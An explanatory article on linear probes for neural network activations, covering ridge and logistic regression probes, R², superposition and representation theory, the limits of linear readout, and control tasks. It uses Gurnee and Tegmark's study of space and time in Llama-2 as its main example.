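# Linear probes as a test of what information a neural network makes linearly available, with the space and time study of language models as the main example

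## What is a linear probe, and what does it measure?

A linear probe is a small statistical model, either a linear regression or a linear classifier, that a researcher fits to the internal numbers of a neural network in order to predict some property of the network's input. The network itself stays fixed. If the input is the name of a town, the property might be the town's latitude; if the input is a photograph, it might be whether there is a lion in it. When the probe predicts well on inputs that played no part in the fit, the property is linearly available at that place in the network. In other words, a weighted sum of the numbers there, plus a constant, gives the property to some stated accuracy. (Papers also write "linearly decodable" or "linearly accessible".)

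The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, in which Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine without disturbing it. In a well-known later study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used probes to look for a map of the world inside Llama-2, Meta's family of language models. Their set-up illustrates the procedure.

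### Layers, tokens and activations

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a chain of layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron is the unit that computes one such sum and applies the function to it. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the last layer's output is close to the target outputs in the training data. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the numbers the layers produce, called activations, vary with the input.

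A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. These pieces, called tokens, can be whole words or fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and then works with one vector per token position. Nearly all language models today are transformers, which have two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions, so the vector at "bat" can include the information that "baseball" came earlier in the sentence. MLP layers consist of neurons like those above and work on each position separately.

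Both kinds of layer compute something from the vector they work on and add the result back to it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer takes its input from this stream through a linear map, which is the main reason to care whether information is linearly available.

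In probing work, "activation" usually means the whole vector a network computes at one layer and one token position for a given input. This vector has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest.

### From activations to a score

Gurnee and Tegmark's largest dataset contains the names and coordinates of 39,585 places around the world. They ran each name through the model and saved each layer's residual stream at the name's last token. (This type of model processes text from left to right, so only the last position can hold information about the whole name.) This gave them one table per layer, with a row for each place and a column for each dimension of the stream.

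They then set some of the rows aside as test items. They fitted a linear map from activations to latitude and longitude on the remaining rows, the training items, and scored the map on its predictions for the test items. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth, which shows where in the network the property becomes linearly available.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit coincidences in its training items, so it must be tested on separate items. Near-duplicates across the training and test sets would make that test unreliable. When Gurnee and Tegmark probed for the release dates of songs, films and books, they therefore kept all of each creator's works in the same set.

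*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe formally. Let $f$ be the network and $f_l(x)$ its activation at layer $l$ for input $x$. The probe is a second function $g$ that predicts a property $z$ from $f_l(x)$. Its score depends on $f$, $g$, and the data used for each. A score such as 87.8, Belinkov's example, can't be judged high or low without something to compare it with.

### Ridge regression and logistic regression

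For a numerical property such as latitude, the usual probe is a ridge regression. Put the activations of the $n$ training items into a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and one column per dimension, and the labels into a matrix $Y$, here with one column for latitude and one for longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe is the weight matrix

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y.$$

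The first term is the sum of squared differences between true and predicted labels. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number $\lambda \geq 0$ that the researcher chooses. $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The expression on the right is the closed form, which gives the best weights without a search. The formula has no constant term. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) includes one and exempts it from the penalty. Subtracting the training means from $A$ and $Y$ before the fit has the same effect.

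The penalty makes the fit more stable than ordinary least squares, which is the formula with $\lambda = 0$. When some columns of $A$ nearly duplicate others, or when there are fewer items than dimensions, many quite different weight matrices fit the training items about equally well, and $A^\top A$ has either no inverse or an unstable one. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) credits the statisticians Hoerl and Kennard with proposing in 1970 to add $\lambda$ along the diagonal, which guarantees an inverse for any positive $\lambda$. The penalty also introduces some bias. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink towards zero, and in the limit only the constant is left and the probe predicts the mean for every item. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes this as accepting a small amount of bias in return for what may be a large cut in variance, which is how much the fitted weights would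 change from one training sample to another.

The shrinking is stronger along directions in which the training activations vary less. The activations can be split into perpendicular directions of variation, where $d_j$ measures how strongly they vary along direction $j$. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) shows that ridge regression multiplies the least-squares fit along each direction by $d_j^2/(d_j^2 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10$, a direction with $d_j^2 = 1000$ keeps 99% of its fit, and one with $d_j^2 = 1$ keeps 9%. A heavily penalised probe can therefore miss a property that the network stores along a direction with little variation, even if the property is stored without any noise.

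The units therefore also matter. Multiplying one column of $A$ by a hundred changes the fit, so statisticians conventionally put all columns on a common scale first. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, using only the training items. For each candidate value, they predicted every training item from a fit to all the others, then kept the value with the smallest error.

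When the property is a category, logistic regression replaces ridge regression. For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes a weighted sum $s = w \cdot h + b$ of the activation $h$ and converts it into a probability, $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. For several classes, it computes one sum per class, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1. The fit minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the probe gives the right class a low probability. The solution has no closed form, but Alain and Bengio point out that the problem is convex, so a fitting procedure cannot get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. Researchers score the probe by its accuracy or by its error rate, the share of test items it gets wrong. If some such probe gets every item right, the classes are linearly separable.

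### R² and rank correlation

For numerical properties the standard score is R², the share of the label's variance that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ are the true values, $\hat y_i$ the predictions and $\bar y$ the mean of the true values. Suppose three test cities lie at latitudes 60, 40 and 20, and a probe predicts 55, 42 and 23. The errors are 5, −2 and −3, and their squares add up to 38. The true values lie 20, 0 and −20 from their mean of 40, and those squares add up to 800. So R² is 1 − 38/800, or 0.95.

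Perfect predictions score 1. Predicting 40 for every city would score 0, and anything worse would score below zero, which can easily happen on items the probe was not trained on. R² also depends on how spread out the test items are. If the three cities had been at 42, 40 and 38, the same errors would have given 1 − 38/8, or −3.75. An R² for places all over the world and an R² for places within one city therefore can't be compared directly as measures of precision.

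Spearman's rank correlation depends only on order. It is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the true values and the ranks of the predictions. In the example, the true values and the predictions have the same north-to-south order, so the rank correlation is 1. It would still be 1 if the probe had predicted 30, 20 and 10, although R² would then fall to −0.75. A high rank correlation with a low R² suggests that the predictions are in the right order but have the wrong scale or offset. Gurnee and Tegmark report both scores.

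### Information that is present and information that is linearly available

A layer's activations can fully determine a property that no linear probe can recover from them. The smallest example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The label is their product, so the two inputs together determine it exactly.

Now take any linear prediction, $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + c$. Averaged over the four cases, its squared error works out at

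$$1 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 + c^2,$$

because all the cross terms cancel. The best choice is to set both weights and the constant to zero, which means predicting 0 every time. The error is then 1, which is also the variance of the label, so R² is 0. More data would not help, and neither would a different penalty.

Next, put these inputs through one layer with two neurons, ReLU($x_1 + x_2$) and ReLU($-x_1 - x_2$).

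| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label $x_1 x_2$ | ReLU($x_1 + x_2$) | ReLU($-x_1 - x_2$) | Sum of the two neurons, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

The last column equals the label in every row. A linear probe on the two neurons, with both weights 1 and a constant of −1, has an R² of 1.

The layer has made one property linearly available, but it has added no information and has lost some. The two middle rows give identical activations, so you can't tell from the neurons which of the two inputs was positive. This makes $x_1$ less linearly available. A linear probe for $x_1$ alone scores an R² of 1 on the inputs and at best 0.5 on the neurons.

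This holds for any deterministic layer, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input. Anyone who has the input can compute the output, so they can learn from the input anything they could learn from the output. This is the data processing inequality. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \leq I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another to an observer with unlimited computing power. A layer can, however, change how much computation it takes to extract the information. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of image data in hexadecimal code. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would warn someone about the lion in time to save them.

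Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) formalized this intuition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They measure how much some data improves an observer's predictions when the observer can use only a restricted family of predictors. With no restriction, this is mutual information. With linear predictors and squared error, it equals the R² of the best linear regression multiplied by the variance of the label, so in the example above it goes from 0 to 1 across the layer. By this measure, computation can create information. For example, decrypting a message adds no information for a reader with unlimited computing power, but it does for readers who can't break the encryption themselves.

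Place names show why the probe is restricted to linear functions. The name "Los Angeles" already determines a latitude, and so would an arbitrary serial number for each place. Measured by mutual information, a bare list of names would therefore count as complete geographical knowledge. But a weighted sum fitted on some places in the list would not give approximately correct latitudes for the others. A linear probe scored on unseen items tests whether a representation makes such predictions possible. If the probe fails, the property may still be present in a form that a linear probe cannot use.

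### What Alain and Bengio found

Similar methods were in use before Alain and Bengio's 2016 paper. Belinkov traces the approach in language research to 2015 work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on static embeddings (one fixed vector per word), and treats the 2016 paper as a concurrent proposal for computer vision. Keller and Eisenmann note that neuroscientists had long been doing essentially the same thing with brain scans, calling it multi-voxel pattern analysis. Alain and Bengio contributed the name "probe" and the practice of putting a probe at every layer of a network and comparing the scores.

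They trained probes on image classifiers to predict the same classes as the networks themselves. The smallest network classified images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Before training, when its weights were still random, probe error fell from 8% at the early layers to 2% at the later ones, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU. Linear availability can therefore rise with depth in an untrained network, so a rise alone is not evidence of learning. After training, the error improved at every step but one.

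The larger networks were ResNet-50 and Inception v3, both trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In ResNet-50 the probe's error on held-out images was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first of sixteen blocks, 0.76 after the seventh and 0.31 after the last. It rose from one block to the next only once, by 0.01. To keep the probes to a manageable size, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel (one of the grids of numbers that a layer produces) over the whole image. The deeper blocks have more channels, 2,048 in the last three against 256 in the first three, so the deeper probes had more inputs. This may explain part of the fall in error, but it cannot explain all of it, since error still fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

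In Inception v3, they gave each probe 1,000 activations picked at random from its layer, and the probes again improved smoothly with depth. They conceded that no way of reducing the number of activations was entirely fair, because one layer might have 4,000 to pick from and another more than 400,000.

They also used probes to find a fault in a network. It had 128 layers of 128 neurons each, far too deep to train on MNIST in the ordinary way, and they added a skip connection that carried the input past the first half of the layers. The network then trained, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half, even though its weights were not zero. The training loss alone would not have revealed that training had left those layers out.

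Alain and Bengio attribute the rise in probe scores with depth to the network's last layer. That layer is itself a linear classifier, so the training loss pushes the activations just before it towards linear separability, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. This explains the high score at the end better than the steady rise before it, since nothing in the training objective requires each layer to improve on the previous one. They call the regularity surprising and leave it for further investigation.

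The explanation also covers only the property the network is trained to output. For other properties, the curve can peak earlier. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study by Bürger and colleagues (2024), who trained linear classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of Llama-3-8B, a later Meta model. The classifiers did best on activations from the middle layers, and with some extra processing, one at layer 12 reached 94% accuracy on test statements. In later layers, the information either disappears or stays in a form that is no longer linearly separable. A linear probe's score drops in both cases, so the drop can't be used to tell them apart.

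## Why does linear availability matter to the neurons that read a layer?

A neuron with a ReLU computes

$$\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $x$ is the vector it receives, $w$ its weights and $b$ a constant. The part inside the brackets is a weighted sum plus a constant, so it has the same form as a linear probe. The weights just come from different places: a researcher fits the probe's weights to labels, whereas training adjusts the neuron's weights to lower the network's loss. If a linear probe can get latitude out of a layer, then some choice of $w$ and $b$ would give a neuron in the next layer the same number to work with.

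If a linear probe can read latitude from a layer, a neuron in the next layer can use it directly. For example, a ReLU neuron could have the same weights as a probe that reads latitude in degrees, but a constant that is 50 lower. It would output 0 for places south of 50°N and, for places further north, the number of degrees above 50. If the layer held latitude only in a form that no weighted sum could extract, a single neuron in the next layer usually couldn't pick it out.

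### Attention heads and normalisation

Attention layers also start from weighted sums. Each attention head multiplies the vector at every position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, so every entry of these is a weighted sum of the original vector's entries. After a softmax, the dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much of the second position's value the head copies to the first. A head can therefore attend to place names, or copy a latitude from one position to another, most directly when those properties are linearly available.

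Llama-2's MLP layers differ slightly from the formula above. Each unit computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth variant of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. Both sums are still linear functions of the same vector.

In most transformers, each layer reads the residual stream through a normalisation step. Llama-2's version divides the whole vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. A neuron's own weights can absorb the multiplication but not the division, because the divisor varies from input to input. If one place name's vector has a root mean square 10% larger than another's, any weighted sum a neuron takes of it comes out about 9% smaller than it would with the other's divisor. The division preserves the sign of a weighted sum and the ratio between two weighted sums of the same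 vector, but not their absolute size. A probe fitted to the raw residual stream, like Gurnee and Tegmark's, is therefore only an approximate guide to the numbers that the next layer's neurons can compute.

### Selecting a feature in one step

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used this property of neurons to argue for the linear representation hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a network's activations are sums of separate features, each with its own direction:

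$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m.$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ for the given input, and $a_i$ is its representation vector, the direction in which the activation moves when that value rises. The features can be complicated functions of the text, and getting from the letters of "Los Angeles" to California is not a linear step. The hypothesis only requires the last step, from the feature values to the activation, to be linear. Its best-known illustration comes from static embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

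They argue that a neuron in the next layer can "select" a linearly represented feature, so that the feature consistently excites or inhibits it. The network could not do this in a single step if the representation were non-linear. For example, no neuron that reads the two inputs from the previous section can select their product, but after one layer of two neurons, any later neuron can. Consistency also helps a network to generalise. A neuron that has learned to respond to "in Europe" along one direction will respond to it in texts about any century, including combinations of place and century that never came up in training.

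Elhage and colleagues also point out that neurons tend to produce linear representations. A neuron whose weights match some pattern outputs a larger number the better the input fits the pattern, and this output corresponds to a direction in the new layer. All this makes linear representations easy for neurons to produce and read. It doesn't prove that trained networks use them for everything, and Elhage and colleagues present the inefficiency of the alternatives as an intuition.

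### A neuron that combines two features

Networks need to respond to combinations of features as well as single ones, and for combinations the accuracy of the readings starts to matter. Suppose a layer holds information about historical events. One weighted sum, $p$, measures whether an event happened in Europe, and another, $q$, measures whether it happened after 1900. Each is within 0.1 of 1 when its feature holds and within 0.1 of 0 when it doesn't. The sum of two weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so a single neuron can compute $\text{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$.

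| In Europe | After 1900 | $p + q$ | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| yes | no | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| no | yes | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| no | no | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 |

The output is at least 0.8 when an event has both features and at most 0.2 otherwise, so the next layer can easily separate the two cases. With errors of up to $\varepsilon$ instead of 0.1, these limits become $1 - 2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$, which are equal at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Above that, the neuron can give a larger output for an event with one feature than for an event with both.

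Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, built this requirement into a definition. A yes-or-no feature $f$ is ε-linearly represented if there is a single vector $r$ such that

$$|r \cdot a(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$$

for every input $x$ under consideration, where $a(x)$ is the activation and $f(x)$ is 0 or 1. (They fold the constant into $r$.) The readings $p$ and $q$ above meet this definition with $\varepsilon$ just over 0.1.

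The example also shows that errors grow. Two readings with errors up to 0.1 produced an output with an error up to 0.2. If a second neuron combines that output with another of the same quality, the error can reach 0.4, and a third neuron in the chain can no longer separate the cases. A network can stop this by cleaning up a reading $r$ along the way. For example,

$$\text{ReLU}(2r - 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(2r - 1.5)$$

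turns every reading up to 0.25 into exactly 0 and every reading from 0.75 upwards into exactly 1. Hänni and colleagues constructed whole layers for this purpose. By alternating them with layers that combine features, they proved that a deep network can carry out a long logical calculation on almost all suitable inputs without losing accuracy. They mention one hint that trained models do something similar. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, Heimersheim and Mendel found in 2023 that small changes to an activation barely changed the output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction.

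### Features that are only linearly separable

A probe can classify every item correctly without giving readings as even as $p$ and $q$. Suppose the Europe reading is positive for every European event and negative for every other, and the date reading does the same for "after 1900", but their sizes vary widely. Event A has readings of +5 and −1, so it took place in Europe before 1900. Event B has +0.1 and +0.1, so it took place in Europe after 1900. The readings add up to 4 for event A and 0.2 for event B, so any threshold that B exceeds, A exceeds too. If a third event has −1 and +5, giving one reading more weight than the other doesn't help. Both features are linearly separable, but no neuron can detect the combination by putting a threshold on the sum.

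Hänni and colleagues make a stronger claim. They state that if the two readings can take any values between −1 and 1, no single layer of neurons, however wide, makes "both features hold" linearly separable. This is too strong as it stands. Three neurons are enough:

$$\text{ReLU}(p) - \text{ReLU}(-p) - \text{ReLU}(p - q) = \min(p, q),$$

and the smaller of two numbers is positive exactly when both are. For event A it is −1, and for event B it is 0.1.

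The proof sketch relies on a limit to how steeply a layer's output can change. This rules out a layer that gives nearly 1 whenever both features hold and nearly 0 otherwise, because inputs on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and their outputs will then be close too. So one layer can make the combination separable, but its readings again vary widely in size, and the next layer has the same problem.

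Perfect accuracy from a logistic regression probe shows that the test items are linearly separable, which is a weaker property than ε-linear representation. R² is a better measure of whether a neuron can combine the feature with others, because it penalises readings of the wrong size. But R² averages the error over items, whereas ε-linear representation limits the error on every item.

### Storing more features than dimensions

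A layer with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. Elhage and colleagues suggest that networks fit them in by superposition, which means giving features directions that overlap slightly. Because of the overlap, an active feature slightly changes the readings of others. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that each is zero for most inputs, because then few are active at once.

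Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks. Each network compressed a list of made-up feature values linearly into fewer dimensions and was trained to restore the list with a linear map followed by a ReLU. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were always active kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never gained from storing more features than it had dimensions. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

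### Representation vectors and probe vectors

Elhage and colleagues treat linear representation and easy linear readout as almost the same thing. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate them in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Features are linearly represented if they combine to form the activation $h$ according to the formula above. They are linearly accessible if each feature $i$ has a probe vector $b_i$ such that $b_i \cdot h$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $z_i$.

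Putting the first formula into the second shows what a probe vector has to do:

$$b_i \cdot h = z_1 (b_i \cdot a_1) + z_2 (b_i \cdot a_2) + \dots + z_m (b_i \cdot a_m).$$

The dot product of $b_i$ with its own feature's representation vector should be close to 1, and its dot products with all the other representation vectors should be close to 0. Any that are not close to 0 are the interference. The formula does not directly constrain the angle between two representation vectors, or between a feature's representation vector and its own probe vector.

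Linear probes can read two features perfectly even when their representation vectors overlap. For example, suppose a layer with two dimensions represents "in Europe" as (1, 0) and "after 1900" as (1, 1). These vectors are 45° apart, so they overlap a great deal, but the probe vector (1, −1) still reads "in Europe" perfectly, and (0, 1) does the same for "after 1900".

| Event | Activation | Reading with (1, −1) | Reading with (0, 1) | Reading with (1, 0) |
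|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In Europe only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After 1900 only | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last column shows the result of reading "in Europe" along its own representation vector. An event in Europe before 1900 and an event elsewhere after 1900 both give 1. The correct probe vector avoids this because it is perpendicular to (1, 1), the representation vector of the other feature.

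So a successful probe's weights don't necessarily show the direction along which the network stores the feature. This matters for anyone who wants to change the feature. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the Europe reading by 1 and doesn't change the date reading, but adding the probe vector (1, −1) raises the Europe reading by 2 and lowers the date reading by 1.

Garg and colleagues show that a feature's probe vector and representation vector can differ much more in direction. They add the same long vector to every representation vector, and another long vector, perpendicular to the first, to every probe vector. All representation vectors then point in nearly the same direction, and each feature's probe vector is nearly perpendicular to its representation vector, but the readings remain accurate. This construction works only with long vectors. If every vector has a length close to 1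 and the errors are small, each feature's probe vector must nearly coincide with its representation vector, and different features must have nearly perpendicular directions.

### How many dimensions the features need

Suppose there are $m$ features, at most $k$ of them are active for any one input, and their values lie between −1 and 1. How many dimensions does a layer need so that every value can be recovered? The answer depends on the method of recovery. If any method is allowed, a number of dimensions of order

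$$k \log(m/k)$$

is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. One method that achieves it searches, among all lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation, for the one with the smallest total size. That search is far beyond a single neuron.

For linear readings, Garg and colleagues prove that a number of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and that at least the order of

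$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log(m/k)$$

is necessary. Leaving out the constants, a million features with 10 active at once would need about 115 dimensions with an unrestricted method and about 1,400 with linear readings. With 100 active, the numbers would be about 920 and 138,000. These figures only indicate growth, but the growth differs a lot: ten times as many active features cost roughly eight times as many dimensions in the first case and a hundred times as many in the second. The total number of features matters much less, since it only enters through a logarithm. For a fixed $k$, a layer can make exponentially many features linearly available as it gets wider.

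The proof that $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough uses random representation vectors. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and with enough dimensions every pair has a dot product below $\varepsilon / k$. If at most $k$ features are active, the total interference stays below $\varepsilon$, even when each feature's probe vector is the same as its representation vector.

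The proof of the lower limit is harder because it has to cover every possible choice of vectors. The dot products $b_i \cdot a_j$ form an $m$-by-$m$ table, whose rank is at most $d$ because the vectors have $d$ dimensions. The mathematician Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on its diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere must have a high rank. If $d$ is too small, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes noticeably. A theorem about graphs then implies that some probe vector must have noticeable interference from at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these push the reading in the same direction, and an input with those $k$ active would give an error above $\varepsilon$.

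Garg and colleagues also prove a version of the lower limit for neurons. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if a neuron's output separates inputs that have a yes-or-no feature from inputs that don't, a threshold on the weighted sum inside the neuron also separates them. Adding a constant and a ReLU therefore doesn't change how the required width grows.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, stresses that these bounds are for the worst case, covering every combination of active features and signs, and that average accuracy can behave differently. With all constants included, the random construction needs about 550,000 dimensions to guarantee errors below 0.1 for a million features with 10 active, while the smallest Llama-2 model has 4,096. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product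 of about 1/64, and interference from 10 active features partly cancels, so the typical error is about 0.05. A probe can therefore have a high average score even when no guarantee holds for every input.

### What changes when features are correlated

The random construction treats all combinations of features as possible, whereas in real text some features regularly occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, where each feature is the presence of one of 10,000 words. It finds that interference between related words can help. For example, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so the direction for "December" can usefully contribute to the reading for "Christmas".

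In the extreme case, two features always have the same value, so one dimension is enough for both. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from the other feature's interference, and the total is exactly right. Prieto and colleagues use the term "linear superposition" for cases where features overlap but a linear decoder can still recover them to a set accuracy. In their experiments, it appeared mainly when the network had very few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. They explain that the penalty favours it because storing features along shared directions takes smaller weights than storing each at full strength and filtering out the interference.

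A network can therefore make more features linearly available than the worst-case bounds suggest, as long as its inputs contain only the usual combinations of features. The reading for a feature then depends partly on which other features are present. In the example with two features, an input with only one of them would give a reading of 0.5 for both. A high probe score on ordinary text would not reveal this dependence.

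### What a neuron can use although a linear probe scores badly

The correspondence between probes and neurons is also imperfect in the other direction. Prieto and colleagues call it non-linear superposition when some decoder recovers a feature accurately but no linear decoder does. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, in which two independent yes-or-no features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so the activation is $h = z_1 - z_2$. The best linear prediction of $z_1$ from $h$ has an R² of exactly 0.5, however rare the features are, because the second feature always contributes as much variance as the first.

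A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(h)$ does much better. It outputs 1 when only the first feature is active and 0 when only the second is. It is wrong only when both are active, because they cancel. If each feature is active for 1% of inputs, the neuron's R² is about 0.99. The neuron uses the same weighted sum as the probe, but its ReLU removes the negative values that worsen the linear prediction. The next layer can easily use the feature, but someone who looked only at the probe's regression score might conclude that half of the information was missing.

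A reading of a rare feature can also have a poor R² even when it is accurate enough to use. Suppose a feature holds for 1% of inputs, and every reading of it is off by 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 sorts all inputs correctly, so a neuron could easily act on the feature. But R² is slightly below zero, because the squared error of 0.01 is larger than the feature's variance of 0.0099. The same errors would give an R² of 0.96 for a feature that holds for half of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value to any particular accuracy.

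### Codes that take more than one layer to read

The argument from a single neuron does not cover what several layers can do together. Suppose a layer stores two independent digits as one number, so that 37 stands for 3 and 7. If all digits are equally common, a linear probe predicts the first digit with an R² of 0.99 and the second with an R² of 0.01. One layer of neurons can still extract the second digit. A pair of neurons can produce a step from 0 to 1 between 9 and 10, another pair can produce a step between 19 and 20, and so on up to the step between 89 and 90. Adding up the nine steps gives the first digit, and subtracting ten times that digit from the original number leaves the second.

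The steps take 18 neurons, whereas a linearly represented digit would take one. This method is also fragile, since a small error in the stored number can turn 39 into 40 and change the second digit from 9 to 0. The example supports the view of Elhage and colleagues that non-linear codes are possible but inefficient. They leave open whether networks can use such codes effectively, but suspect that networks will tend not to. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the network can't use a feature. A single neuron's ReLU may be enough to read it, as with the two features that share one dimension. If not, several neurons or layers together may still extract it.

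### Available features that no neuron reads

If a feature is linearly available, a suitable neuron could read it, but the next layer may not contain such a neuron. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer computes only one weighted sum per neuron, whereas the previous layer may make exponentially many features linearly available. Most of those features can't have a neuron to themselves.

Features can even become linearly available by accident. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights ε-linearly represents the combination "both hold" for every pair of its input features, as long as only a few of them are active at once. Four neurons are enough to show why. Let their weights on $p$ and $q$ be the four possible combinations of +1 and −1, with no constant. Add the outputs of the two neurons whose weights have equal signs, subtract the outputs of the other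 two, and halve the result. This gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|p + q| - |p - q|\right),$$

which is 1 when $p$ and $q$ are both 1, and 0 when either is 0. A wide random layer contains many neurons of each of these four types for every pair of features, and the effects of all other features roughly average out.

A linear probe on such a layer could find "in Europe and after 1900", even though the layer is untrained and nothing after it uses the combination. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Samuel Marks found in 2024 that probes on language models can detect whether exactly one of two arbitrarily chosen features is present. They conclude that even a direction that accounts for 80% of a feature's variance may not be strong evidence that the model uses the feature.

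## How much of a probe's success belongs to the probe?

A powerful enough probe can produce a label that the network never computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own abilities as well as their materials. Alain and Bengio's comparison with thermometers suggests instead that a probe only registers what a layer already contains.

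### What a probe can compute by itself

The product of two inputs, from the first section, is the smallest example. No linear probe can read it from the inputs, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute the two ReLU neurons and so score perfectly on the raw inputs, without using the network being probed.

Suppose a network sees pictures of two numbers and outputs their product. At some middle layer the two numbers are linearly available, but the network multiplies them only in later layers. A flexible probe on the middle layer can do the multiplication itself, so a researcher who used one would conclude that the network multiplies earlier than it does. A linear probe would find the product only once the network had made it linearly available. The usual practical argument for linear probes is that the more a probe can compute, the less we can conclude about the network from the probe's success.

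Linear probes can still do a little computing. In the same network, one trained on the middle layer could compute the sum of the two numbers, even if the network never adds them.

A linear probe can also fit labels that have nothing to do with the activations. Each training item gives one equation, and each weight is one unknown. With 8,192 dimensions and 8,000 places, least squares can normally fit any latitudes exactly, including ones drawn at random. With more items than dimensions, the fit to random labels is only partial, but on average it still explains about $d/n$ of their variance in the training set, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of items. For 39,585 places and 8,192 dimensions, that is about 21%. A ridge penalty lowers this share.

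Testing a probe on unseen items shows whether it has only memorized its training labels. If each place were given a random latitude, R² on the test set would be about zero or negative, because the latitudes of new places couldn't be predicted. A good test score shows that the probe has found a regularity that extends beyond its training items. It doesn't show whether the network or the probe computed the result, since a probe that has learned to multiply will also multiply new numbers correctly. Testing also gives little protection against memorization when the same items appear in both the training and test sets. Most words in a test set of sentences also occur in the training set, so a probe can do well just by memorizing each word's label.

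### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed a test for this last problem. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. Given the activation for a word in a sentence, the probe had to pick one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "run" was assigned "adjective", it was tagged as an adjective in every sentence. A probe can only get these tags right by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

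| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
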